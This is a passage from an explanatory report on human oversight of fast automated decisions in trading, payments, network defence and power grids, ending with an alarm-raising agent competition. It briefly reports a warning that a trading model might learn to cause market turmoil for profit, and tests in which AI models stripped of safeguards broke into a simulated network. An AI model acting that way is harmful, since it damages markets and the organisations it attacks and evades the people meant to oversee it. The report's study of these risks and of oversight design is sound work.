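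The EU's rules are more detailed. They are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which combines automatic limits with tasks for people:

| Control | What it does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Price collars and order limits | Block orders with an abnormal price, value or size before they reach the exchange | Set the limits beforehand |
| Execution throttle | Disables the trading system after a preset number of repeated executions | Decide whether to switch it back on |
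| Real-time alerts | Warn staff within five seconds of the event | Investigate, and withdraw from the market if necessary |
| Kill function | Cancels any or all of the firm's open orders immediately | Decide when to use it |

The execution throttle addresses the kind of failure that ruined Knight. At 1,500 trades a second, a hypothetical limit of 10,000 repeated executions would have disabled the faulty server in about seven seconds. Alerts are too slow to stop such a failure, since a system at Knight's speed can make more than 7,000 trades in the five seconds an alert can take. They are useful for the slower decision about whether the firm should leave the market.

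Under these controls, the machine can stop without anyone's permission, but a designated employee has to restart it. A firm can send an order that its limits have blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after the risk-management department has checked it and a named individual has authorised it. The law therefore lets a program act without approval inside limits that people have set, and requires approval outside them, where the program has already stopped and people have time to think.

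ESMA's briefing also distinguishes between hard and soft blocks. A hard block is a limit that traders cannot override, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit. A soft block has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who can recheck the order and send it anyway. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block require some effort, such as re-entering the order's details, so that traders are less likely to approve an order without thinking.

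### Where AI fits into the trading rules

The EU's financial rules don't specifically mention AI, but ESMA's non-binding briefing applies them to it. A firm is engaged in algorithmic trading if a computer determines any detail of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves the order before it goes out. By that definition, a language-model agent that chose a share and a price would be subject to the same limits, throttles and kill function as any other trading program. If the agent only suggested an opportunity, and a person then worked out and placed the order without an algorithm, the algorithmic trading rules would not apply.

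Testing is the harder requirement. ESMA expects firms to be able to test and control each algorithm and to explain how AI affects its decisions. It recommends that firms consider retesting whenever they retrain a machine-learning component, and warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. A firm can test a racing program against recorded market data because the program can take only a few actions. An agent that reads news, writes its own analysis and invents strategies would be much harder to test this way, though the firm could still cap its orders.

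ESMA notes that the EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses currently leaves out AI-based trading, so the Act's human oversight requirement doesn't apply to it. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that more autonomous models could lead many firms to take similar positions and sell together in a crisis, and that a model might learn that turmoil is profitable and act to cause it. Order limits protect against a program that trades too much, but both of these problems could occur without any single order looking abnormal.

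### One card payment

Payment fraud checks allow more time than trading decisions and involve asking a different person. When a customer taps a card to buy headphones for £80, the shop's terminal sends a request to the shop's bank, which passes it through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the customer's bank. The customer's bank checks the account and estimates the risk of fraud from details such as the amount, the place and the customer's past spending. Its answer travels back the same way, and the terminal displays "approved" or "declined", usually within a few seconds.

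The risk estimate takes only a small part of this time. Mastercard announced in 2024 that its newest scoring system needs less than 50 milliseconds. Rules and narrow trained classifiers do the scoring, so it is fixed automation. No bank employee could review a payment while the customer waits, and no bank could employ enough people to review millions of payments a day.

The customer, however, is standing at the till and knows whether the payment is genuine. The terminal can require a PIN. For many online purchases, British and European rules require the bank to check the buyer's identity more thoroughly, often through a prompt on the buyer's phone, and the purchase waits until the buyer responds. The system therefore often waits for a person's answer, even though this is one of the standard examples of an instant automated decision. It can wait because the buyer is already paying attention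 and has a reason to answer quickly.

### Declining first and asking afterwards

If the bank finds a payment suspicious and can't check with the customer during the purchase, it can decline the payment and text the customer to ask whether it was genuine. A customer who replies "yes" can try the card again. This is another holding action. It works well for the headphones, because the second attempt takes only a minute, but badly for someone buying the last ticket for a flight, or petrol at night with no phone signal.

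Whether to decline depends on the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and *D* the harm done by declining an honest payment. The bank should decline when

$$p\,L > (1-p)\,D, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{D}{L+D}$$

With a loss of £80 from a fraudulent payment and a harm of £5 from a wrongly declined one, the threshold is about 6 percent. If a prompt text message lets most honest customers complete their purchase, reducing the average harm to £1, the threshold falls to just over 1 percent. A bank that can quickly check with customers after blocking a payment can therefore justify blocking more payments.

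Because fraud is rare, a fraud classifier can block many more honest payments than fraudulent ones. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 payments of £80, ten are fraudulent. A classifier that catches 80 percent of frauds and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of honest payments will block eight frauds and about 50 honest payments, so about six in seven blocked payments are honest. The classifier prevents £640 of fraud, so it is worth using if each wrong decline does £5 of harm (£250 in total), but not if each does £15 (£750).

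The party that sets the threshold may not bear all of these losses. If the bank has to cover fraud, but a wrongly declined payment loses the shop a sale and leaves the customer without headphones, the bank has a reason to decline too often. Asking customers afterwards helps the bank correct individual mistakes and, if they reply, learn how often its classifier is wrong.

### Ten seconds or four working days

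Bank transfers are harder to reverse than card payments because a thief can move the money on once it reaches the other account. EU Regulation 2024/886 requires instant transfers to arrive within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to offer these transfers to customers since October 2025.

Suppose a customer wants to send €3,000 to a builder and enters the builder's name and account number. Before the customer confirms the transfer, the bank has to check whether the name matches the account. If it doesn't, the bank has to warn the customer, who can stop and phone the builder. The ten-second limit starts only when the bank receives the confirmed order. Within that time, the bank has to check the balance and the risk of fraud and send the money, and the builder's bank has to credit it. If the transfer looks suspicious, the customer's bank can refuse it and contact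 the customer, who can place a new order later.

The EU law that shortened the window for a transfer to ten seconds also has banks and customers settle several other likely questions before the window opens. Customers can set a maximum amount for instant transfers, which serves as a briefing. Banks must check their customers against the EU's sanctions lists at least once a day, rather than during each transfer.

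Since October 2024, Britain has instead allowed banks to delay an outgoing payment until the end of the fourth business day after receiving the order. By the end of the next business day after receiving it, the bank must have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by someone other than the payer. The delay may last only as long as the bank needs to contact the customer or others, such as the police. The bank must normally tell the customer about the delay and what information would help to resolve it. The decision is much the same as under the ten-second limit, so the difference in the time allowed is mainly a choice by legislators.

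The British rule is aimed at scams in which customers make the payment themselves, for example because a caller has pretended to be from their bank. Asking "Was this you?" does not help, because the customer will truthfully answer yes within seconds and the money will go to the thief. A useful answer may require a longer conversation, in which a bank employee asks who suggested the transfer and the customer has time to become doubtful. Extra time therefore makes the customer more likely to answer and also improves the answer.

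The delay also harms some honest customers, since a builder may stop work or a seller may choose another buyer. This is presumably why the law requires banks to have a specific suspicion before they hold a transfer, however large.

A language-model agent could be useful during such a delay, for example by collecting the records an investigator needs. It would have hours or days, so it could easily ask someone. The classifier can still make the fast decision to send or block a payment. The EU's AI Act exempts fraud detection from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so banks have some freedom to try such agents without the Act's full set of duties.

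Agents are also beginning to appear on the customer's side. Aldridge describes software agents that use language models to search for goods, negotiate and pay with little or no human involvement. If such an agent buys the headphones, the bank can no longer assume that the customer is at the till or looking at the checkout page. The customer may be asleep when the prompt arrives. Users of Electric Elves took about an hour to answer on a handheld device, and the owner of a shopping agent could easily take as long to answer a bank. Owners could reduce the need for such questions by setting a budget and a list of permitted shops beforehand. If the headphones fell outside those limits, the agent could usually leave them in the basket until its owner woke up.

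## Stopping intruders in computer networks

After a company notices an intruder in its network, the intruder keeps working while somebody decides what to do. A bank, by contrast, can stop a theft by blocking the suspicious payment and question the customer afterwards. Network defence is therefore one of the better cases for machines that act without asking, provided that intruders are faster than the people who respond to them.

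### How fast intruders move

An intruder usually gets into one machine or account first and uses it to reach others that matter more. Breakout time is the time between getting in and first moving to another machine. This is the natural window for a decision, because before breakout a defender can end the intrusion by cutting off a single machine. Afterwards, the defender has to find out where else the intruder has gone.

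CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, reports that the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes. It calls this a 65 percent increase in speed from 2024, which implies an average of about 48 minutes that year. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion the attackers began stealing data within four minutes. These figures cover only intrusions tracked by CrowdStrike's own staff, and the company sells tools for responding quickly, so it benefits if customers find them alarming.

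Many intrusions can be much faster than the 29-minute average. If breakout times followed an exponential distribution, half of all intruders would break out within 20 minutes, 16 percent within five minutes and 1.5 percent within 27 seconds. The real distribution may differ, but a team that prepares for the average will be too late in a large share of cases.

Attackers' AI agents can be faster than the average. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers whose agents looked for exposed credentials and then used them inside the organisations they belonged to. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that one agent took data within five minutes of starting its search. Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) points out that this is one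 observed case, not an average. Some of that time passed before the agent touched the victim's systems, so the victim had less than five minutes to respond.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) on 24 November. The agency said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The attackers are faster and more persistent, but the weaknesses they exploit are not new. Weaknesses that could once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found within minutes, according to UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks*. This gives organisations less time to repair a fault before somebody finds it.

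Other intrusions leave defenders hours to respond. One group that Microsoft tracks took just under three hours to get from its first attempts to privileged access. Black Engineer's *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* mentions, with little detail, an AI-driven intrusion that went undetected for 44 hours. That was enough time to consult a human, but the defenders didn't know about the intrusion.

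A single intrusion can give defenders hours to respond at one stage and only minutes at another. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who spent about 15.5 hours mapping a company's cloud systems, making roughly one lookup every three minutes. The main burst of destruction lasted about seven minutes and included more than 100 attempts to delete data stores, roughly one every four seconds. If an analyst had acknowledged an alarm five minutes into that burst, about 70 percent of it would already have been over. The mapping, which presumably came mostly before the deletions, left plenty of time to phone someone, but a lookup every three minutes is much easier to miss than rapid deletions.

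### How long defenders take

In Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026), Florian Roth, head of research at the security firm Nextron Systems, says an alert can arrive in seconds, but the decision to take offline a production system (one that the business runs on) can still take an hour. This is an expert's estimate, not a measurement, but such a delay is plausible because people have to understand the alert and agree to an expensive step.

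On 17 November 2026, attackers published a malicious version of Microsoft Agent Framework, a toolkit for building AI agents, on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's administrators quarantined it after about 31 minutes, according to a Romanian news report, *Un program oficial Microsoft a fost compromis de hackeri*. The attackers published another version two minutes later, which the administrators quarantined after about eight minutes.

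The improvement fits the pattern in the driving and control-room studies, where people respond faster to a problem they have just seen. Based on the usual rate of downloads, the two versions may have been installed on about 150 computers. If the downloads came at an even rate, quarantining the first version in eight minutes would have prevented about 90 of those installations.

Neither figure is a good guide to how long a typical company takes, because PyPI's administrators only had to withdraw one package, which is far less disruptive than stopping a factory's ordering system. Even those times would be too slow to stop many intruders before breakout. If breakout times are exponentially distributed, a team that always took eight minutes from the moment of entry would be too late for 24 percent of intruders. At 31 minutes it would be too late for 66 percent, and at an hour for 87 percent.

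The timeline below generously assumes that an alarm sounds as soon as the intruder gets in and that the analyst on call acknowledges it within five minutes, a common target.

| Time since entry | What the intruder may have done | What the analyst is doing | What a human answer can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 seconds | Reached another machine, in CrowdStrike's fastest case | Hasn't yet picked up the phone | Nothing about the first move, but how far the intruder gets after it |
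| 5 minutes | Taken data, as in Microsoft's case | Has just acknowledged the alarm | Whether the intruder can use the same credentials again and take more |
| 29 minutes | Reached another machine, in the average case | Has had 24 minutes to investigate | Whether to isolate the first machine in time, if approval comes quickly |
| 60 minutes | Had half an hour to spread, in the average case | May only now have a decision about production systems | How much to shut down, and what to restore first |

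It is therefore impossible for a human to approve the first containment step in 27 seconds, and practically impossible in five minutes. In 29 minutes, approval is feasible for a small step, such as isolating one laptop, and there may be time for a ten-minute veto period.

An analyst can often help most by supplying a fact the software doesn't have. Suppose an administrator's account starts copying large files at three in the morning. An intruder may be using the account, or the administrator may be moving the files to a new server at that hour because the office is empty. The software can't tell which from the copying alone, but the administrator's manager can. A bank in this position asks the customer. A company has to be more careful about whom it asks, because an intruder who controls the administrator's account can read the message and reply that all is well. The company therefore has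 to ask another way, such as by phone, which takes longer.

### What automatic containment does

Security software can limit an intruder's access before anyone replies. It usually uses fixed rules or a narrow trained classifier that compares events with expected behaviour. For example, a bookkeeper's laptop might suddenly try to contact hundreds of machines it has never contacted. One odd event normally produces only an alert. The software acts by itself when its confidence passes a preset threshold, either because several signs coincide or because one sign is close to conclusive.

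| Action | Immediate effect | How staff undo it | Harm if the software was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a machine | Blocks its network traffic, except the link to the security team | Release it remotely | Its user can't work; if it is a server, everyone who depends on it is affected |
| Suspend an account | Blocks new sign-ins and, if set up properly, ends open sessions | Restore the account, usually with a new password | A person or an application loses access |
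| Quarantine a file | Moves the file to where it can't run | Put it back | A program, or the whole computer, may stop working |

All three actions are meant to contain the intruder until a person can investigate. An isolated laptop keeps its data and activity records, and the analyst can examine it through the remaining link without the intruder spreading. Organisations commonly require human approval for steps that are harder to reverse or that affect more people, such as wiping a machine, switching off a production system or disconnecting a whole site.

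The bank's rule for declining payments explains this division. Containing a suspected intrusion is worthwhile when the probability that it is real exceeds *D*/(*L* + *D*), where *D* is the harm from a wrong containment and *L* is the loss from leaving a real intruder alone. Suppose *L* is £500,000. If isolating the bookkeeper's laptop by mistake wastes £200 worth of work, the threshold is 0.04 percent, and the software should isolate it on slight suspicion. If stopping the ordering system by mistake costs £100,000, the threshold is about 17 percent. The software should then wait for an analyst who can find out more within a few minutes, unless the intruder is likely to finish first.

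Application accounts are harder to handle than people's accounts. The attacker who deleted the data stores used two of them. Suspending a bookkeeper's account locks out one person, but suspending the account that a payroll program uses stops everyone's pay until someone notices. Although somebody should be responsible for each application account, there is no owner who can answer a phone call at night.

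### Wrong containments

As with card fraud, real intrusions are rare, so most automatic containments may be mistakes. Suppose a company has 5,000 laptops, one real intrusion a year, and software that wrongly isolates each laptop once every 1,000 days on average. The software catches the intruder but also isolates about five laptops by mistake every day, or 1,825 a year.

At £200 each, these mistakes cost £365,000 a year, less than the £500,000 the software saves by stopping the intruder. The cost of each mistake depends heavily on how quickly staff release the laptop, so a human answer is still valuable even when it comes too late to approve the isolation. But staff who deal with five false alarms a day may start releasing machines without looking closely, much as people in the earlier sections approved actions too hurriedly.

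The worst mistakes happen on many machines at once. In April 2010, an update to McAfee's antivirus software wrongly identified a normal Windows XP file as a virus and quarantined it. Computers in companies, universities and hospitals restarted over and over or lost their network connections. Restoring the file would undo the damage, but computers without a network connection couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Staff can undo a containment remotely only if they can still reach the machine over the network, which is why isolation software leaves a link open.

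Containment can also affect far more than the compromised system, even when the threat is real. On 5 June 2026, GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories (project folders) after attackers had added malicious code to one of them. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) traces the malicious code to a contributor's account that attackers had already taken over. Particle News reports that automated systems had flagged the malicious changes and that disabling the repositories disrupted developers' work.

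Disabling the 73 repositories was reasonable. When an attacker has used one account, the defender doesn't know at first what else the attacker has changed, and checking 73 repositories takes longer than disabling them. But developers who relied on repositories the attacker hadn't touched also lost access. An agent that weighs only the harm from the intruder would always disable more repositories, so somebody has to tell it beforehand how much disruption is acceptable.

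### How much language-model agents may do alone

Nearly all of this describes fixed automation. A language-model agent could do more, such as reading the records of an unfamiliar intrusion, working out which accounts the intruder has used, and choosing how to contain the intrusion. It could also misread the records and suspend the wrong accounts.

In *One does not simply defend agentically* (September 2026), Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, explained why defenders can't use AI as attackers do. He starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers' problems are technical and defenders' are political. An attacker whose agent crashes a server by mistake has usually lost only a target, but a defender whose agent does the same has damaged the organisation it was supposed to protect. Defenders therefore need the consent of whoever depends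 on the server before taking that risk. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow while automated defences struggle to keep up.

Official advice in 2026 is cautious. The NCSC and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States tell organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks, according to a summary that New Business reprinted, which also mentions cyber defence as an area where agents can help. One reason for caution is that problems are harder to spot when agents act faster than people can review, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* describes further NCSC advice to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, keep human oversight and be able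 to "pull the plug" quickly.

This advice can reasonably be read as allowing an agent to isolate a bookkeeper's laptop without approval, since a mistake does little harm and staff can undo it, but not to shut down the ordering system on its own judgement. But the advice isn't binding, and the Pentagon's directive and the EU's AI Act largely don't cover network defence, so the owner mostly decides how far an agent may go.

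FutureScot describes Cyber Shield, a planned programme by the NCSC and a British ministry that will use agents and the most capable AI models to identify and respond to attacks across the country. Darktrace, another seller of defences, calls containment at machine speed critical in an analysis of AI security, but warns that too much automation and misplaced trust become risks themselves. Neither the plan nor Darktrace's recommendation shows that organisations already let language-model agents contain serious intrusions without approval.

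A shutdown switch is also a weak safeguard for an agent that works quickly. If an agent wrongly suspends one account per second and someone stops it after five minutes, 300 people are locked out. The trading rules suggest a better design, which is a limit at which the agent has to stop by itself. For example, a company could let an agent isolate up to ten laptops an hour and require approval for the eleventh. This limit could delay the response to a fast intruder, who may have reached more than ten laptops. But without a limit, an attacker could deliberately trigger false alarms to make the agent shut down the company.

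### Responding faster or refusing in advance

Security specialists draw opposite lessons from how little time defenders have. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says that security teams have to be faster than the attacker to win. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* argues that institutions should rely less on speed and more on systems that refuse access unless someone has authorised it. It points out that a team can acknowledge an alarm within its five-minute target and still find that the data has already gone.

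Its example is a German manufacturer that hires a software vendor to organise one customer's engineering drawings. Overnight, the vendor's account reads thousands of files, as it should, and then requests a drawing that belongs to a different customer. A detector that looks for unusual volumes of activity would have trouble catching this request, because it follows thousands of permitted ones. A file service configured with the limits of the job can refuse it before anyone finds out whether the vendor made a mistake or an intruder has stolen the account.

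People can decide in advance which access to refuse and have the system enforce those decisions. If they settled whether an account may see a drawing when they signed the contract, the system doesn't have to wait for their answer during an attack, even if the intruder needs only 27 seconds. Roth also wants organisations to withdraw whatever they can't justify keeping, including features, connections to suppliers and sometimes entire services, because attackers can't break into what has been removed.

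Under this remedy, an intruder with valid credentials can still do everything their owner may do. In the German example, a thief who took over the vendor's account could still copy all the drawings that the vendor was allowed to read. In the case of the deleted data stores, locks set beforehand blocked part of the damage without an analyst, but the attacker deleted most of the stores it targeted because the stolen account had permission to delete them. Narrower permissions would have saved more of the stores but would also have stopped some legitimate work, so Eurasia Review sensibly proposes to test whether the vendor can finish its job on time as well as whether the service refuses everything else.

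Defenders also can't close every route, because they don't know them all. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, on a simulated company network with strong controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both broke in on every completed run. The models ran without their safeguards against misuse, and the NCSC's Peter Haigh cautions that the results aren't evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. His caveat favours the advocates of response, because defenders may still detect an intruder they failed to keep out.

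Some measures fall between the two remedies because they slow the intruder down or make detection more certain. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists limits on how many requests an account may make, and decoys in places where no legitimate user would go. The group that needed three hours made more than 151,000 failed attempts to sign in, at up to 2,900 a minute. If the company had accepted only 29 a minute in total, that many attempts would have taken more than three and a half days. (A limit on the whole company would also lock out some staff on a Monday morning, and a limit per internet address does less, because attackers can change addresses.)

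Decoys, such as a fake password file, can help reduce false alarms. The bookkeeper has no reason to open the file, so if her laptop opens it, the software can isolate the laptop with far more confidence than unusual traffic would justify. Decoys work well now because AI attack tools "trade stealth for speed", in the NCSC's words, and access nearly everything they find. The agency warns that later tools may be stealthier.

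The NCSC expects AI-driven defence to become the best answer eventually, but wants organisations to put the basics first while it matures. That order seems right for decisions that can't wait, because refusing access takes effect at once without an agent's judgement, and every route closed this way leaves fewer alarms for people and software to handle. Containment is still necessary, since a person or software has to act when an intruder gets in with a valid account. Haigh advises organisations to be able to isolate compromised systems while keeping critical services running. To do that within minutes, staff have to decide beforehand which services are critical and which machines the software may cut off without calling anyone.

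## Power grids and other infrastructure

Running an electricity grid involves some decisions that must be made too quickly for any person and others that people make a day ahead, and a single broken tree branch can lead to both.

### One fault, four deadlines

Suppose a storm drops a branch onto a high-voltage line in Europe, and current flows through it to the ground. Protective relays, devices that measure current and voltage at each end of the line, detect the fault within a few hundredths of a second. They signal circuit breakers to open without consulting a human operator, and the line is usually dead within about a tenth of a second. A longer delay could destroy equipment and disturb generators far away.

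If the line was carrying the output of a large power station, the grid now has more demand than supply. Its generators slow down, and the frequency of the current falls below the normal 50 hertz (Hz). Other power stations automatically raise their output within seconds. If that isn't enough, automatic load shedding disconnects customers in steps. In Spain, it disconnects pumps at hydroelectric plants first, at 49.5 and 49.3 Hz, and then other customers from 49 Hz, according to *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) by REE, Spain's grid operator.

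A standard approximation shows how long this takes. If a share Δ*p* of generation disappears and nothing else responds, the frequency falls by Δ*f* in

$$W = \frac{2H\,\Delta f}{f_0\,\Delta p}$$

seconds. Here *f*<sub>0</sub> is the normal frequency, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could replace their full output. With *H* at 5 seconds and a loss of 10 percent, the frequency reaches 49 Hz in two seconds. With a loss of 2 percent it takes ten, and the other power stations will probably stop the fall before then.

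Once the frequency is steady, operators must deal with the lines that took over the lost line's load. An overloaded line heats up and sags over several minutes, which leaves time to phone a power station or switch the current to another route. But starting an idle gas-fired power station can take an hour and a half, so planners must decide the day before which stations to keep ready.

| Layer | Time limit | Who or what decides | What people settle beforehand |
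|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays | about 0.1 s | Fixed automation on each line | Which readings count as a fault, and how long to wait |
| Automatic load shedding | seconds | Fixed automation that measures frequency | Who loses power first, and at what frequency |
| Rebalancing | minutes | Control-room operators | Procedures, operating limits and reserves |
| Planning | hours to a day | Planners, starting from market results | Forecasts, and the minimum number of stations needed |

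The fast layers give the slow ones time to act. A relay cuts off one line to keep the rest of the grid running while people work out what to do next. Two large blackouts show what happens when people don't use that time, or when the fast layers respond to the wrong problem.

### An hour without alarms in 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit parts of eight American states and Ontario. It affected about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003). The grid collapsed in minutes, but the problems that led to the collapse had developed over a much longer period.

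The *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, 2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, a utility in Ohio. The alarm software in its control room stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m., and the operators didn't know. Between 3:05 and 3:41, three major lines sagged into overgrown trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Neighbouring utilities phoned to report problems, but the operators were slow to believe that anything serious was wrong. FirstEnergy's computer staff had received an automatic page about the failed server, but they restarted it without checking with the operators that the alarms worked again.

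At 4:05:57 a backup relay disconnected another major line, Sammis–Star, although the line had no fault. The relay had measured high current and low voltage, which can look like a distant short circuit. The remaining lines then overloaded one after another, and by about 4:13 the cascade was largely over.

The operators had an hour between the loss of the first major line and the loss of Sammis–Star. The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron, 2.4 percent of the demand that eventually lost power, might have prevented the blackout. An agent that noticed the first failure could have phoned the control room, explained what it saw and asked for a decision with most of the hour left. The operators had enough time but lacked information, so the early phase is not a precedent for acting without asking.

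In the last seven minutes, by contrast, relays acted automatically, each using only the readings from its own line. Engineers had set them to respond to short circuits, and some responded to an overload as if it were one. A relay opened the Sammis–Star line, a quick, preset action that usually protects a grid but here spread the failure.

### Twenty-seven seconds in 2025

The blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 was faster and was caused by high voltage. Grid equipment exchanges reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. A surplus of reactive power raises the voltage. Power stations can absorb some of the surplus, and so can shunt reactors, which are large coils that operators connect when the voltage is too high.

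Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was. When their output fell, they absorbed less and the voltage rose. If it rose too far, protective devices disconnected more plants, which raised the voltage further.

ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing by the European association of grid operators on its investigation, gives the times of the main losses to the second. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a trade-press summary of the 472-page report, and REE's account cover the preceding half hour. The last column is a judgement based on those times.

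| Time | What happened | Room for a human decision |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | Power and voltage swung back and forth across the grid in several episodes | Yes. Operators cut exports and reconnected lines, as their procedures laid down |
| 12:22–12:32 | The swings stopped and the voltage recovered | Yes. Operators reconnected some reactors and called for a gas-fired station |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | The voltage rose quickly as wind and solar output fell | Enough for one prepared action at most |
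| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, with the loss of 355 MW | None. The next loss came 19 seconds later |
| 12:33:16–12:33:18 | Another 1,655 MW disconnected | None |
| 12:33:19–12:33:24 | Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, the links to France opened, and the grid collapsed | None |

The collapse came 27 seconds after the first large loss. An extract from the full report, reposted under the title *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026), says that the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for only 16 seconds. ENTSO-E's incident scale doesn't count a high voltage until it has lasted 30 seconds.

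Spain's grid already had shunt reactors, which lower voltage, but only about 58 percent of their capacity was connected at 12:32. ENTSO-E says operators couldn't connect the rest in time because they had to switch it by hand. They had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when the swings were pulling the voltage down. The gas-fired station would not have reached its minimum output until 14:00.

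It is less clear whether the operators should have done more before 12:32. REE maintains that the grid was normal at noon and that there was no way to predict what followed. It puts much of the blame on power stations that failed to absorb the reactive power they should have. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) by EPRI, an American research institute, points out that high voltage had already disconnected some customers at around 10:30. EPRI thinks many operators elsewhere would have responded by running the grid more cautiously, for example by starting hydroelectric plants, which can help much sooner than gas plants. Both organisations have reasons to favour their own accounts, since REE ran the grid and two electricity companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review. If EPRI is right, people had about two hours to decide what to do, but nobody recognised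 this at the time.

EPRI also reports that the operators carried out more than a hundred switching actions by hand that morning. In one ten-minute stretch they disconnected 17 reactors, reconnected five lines and twice changed the voltage settings of the direct-current link to France. Software that checks a grid for hidden risks typically runs every 5, 10 or 15 minutes, so its results can be out of date if the grid has changed since the last run. EPRI doesn't know which tools the Spanish control room had, but the operators may have been acting faster than their computers could check the effects, even though people are usually the slow part of such a system.

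Automatic load shedding worked as designed but couldn't stop the collapse. It disconnects customers to correct a shortage of generation, which also raises the voltage. It acted within seconds, but it followed a plan that people had made for another kind of emergency, so a faster decision-maker with the same plan would have done no better.

The investigators recommend automatic control of shunt reactors, as well as emergency plans that cover rapid voltage changes. According to Power Magazine, the investigators' simulations show that larger reserves for absorbing reactive power could have prevented the cascade. A controller that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a set level is simple, fixed automation. Nothing in the investigation suggests that the last minute required open-ended reasoning.

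### Half an hour in a nuclear plant

Spain's arrangements depended on operators acting within about a minute. Nuclear engineers usually don't rely on operators to act that quickly. German safety standards, for example, require automatic systems to control an accident for the first 30 minutes. Operators may act during that time, but the plant's safety must not depend on it.

The human cognitive reliability curve predicts that nearly every crew would respond within a few minutes, so the rest of the half hour is best understood as time to get the diagnosis right. The rule sets how long people need and requires designers to keep the plant in a safe state until then, whereas the usual question is whether people can act fast enough for the machine. Grid operators can't fully copy this because they don't control everything connected to the grid, but they could have done so with the reactors in Spain.

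### An agent with a limited number of alarms

If people need half an hour, an agent has to warn them half an hour before it gets into trouble. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2021 competition that tested whether agents could do that. Researchers from the French grid operator RTE and several other institutions organised the competition, which attracted 100 participants.

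Each agent ran a simulated grid through 24 separate weeks, in five-minute steps. It could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions and adjust the output of power stations. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day, for two to eight hours. If any customer lost power, the week ended in failure.

The agent could also raise an alarm to tell a human operator that it had low confidence in its own actions and which of three areas was in danger. Each alarm used one unit of the operator's attention. The agent could store at most three units and regained 1.5 per day, so after using all three it had to wait 16 hours before it could raise another alarm.

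An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure. The organisers considered 35 minutes ideal, because the operator would then have time to study the problem. Anything later than 10 minutes was too late for that, and anything earlier than an hour was too vague. Avoiding failure earned 100 points. Failing without a valid alarm cost 200. If the agent failed after a valid alarm, *m* minutes ahead, it earned

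$$100\left(1-\frac{|35-m|}{25}\right)\times F$$

where *F* is 1 for the right area and 0.67 for a wrong one. The scores in the results actually fit a more generous version, in which the fraction is squared. Alarms made up 30 percent of the final score and the cost of running the grid the other 70.

| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed without failure | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Failures with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
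| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Time with too little attention left for an alarm | 1.5% | 10% |
| Alarm score | 51.9 | 31.2 |
| Total score | 57.5 | 47.6 |

The best agent gave no useful warning before three of its eight blackouts. Together, the two agents had seven failures without a valid alarm. In six of these, the last alarm came 10 minutes ahead, which was just too late, and in the other it came 75 minutes ahead. By the squared formula, eight of their nine valid alarms named the wrong area. An operator who trusted those eight would have first studied the wrong part of the grid.

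Some of the good timing was also luck. Marot and colleagues note that in two of the weeks, both agents had used up their attention budget by the time they failed, and would probably have raised another alarm if they could. Their last alarm happened to come about 35 minutes before the failure.

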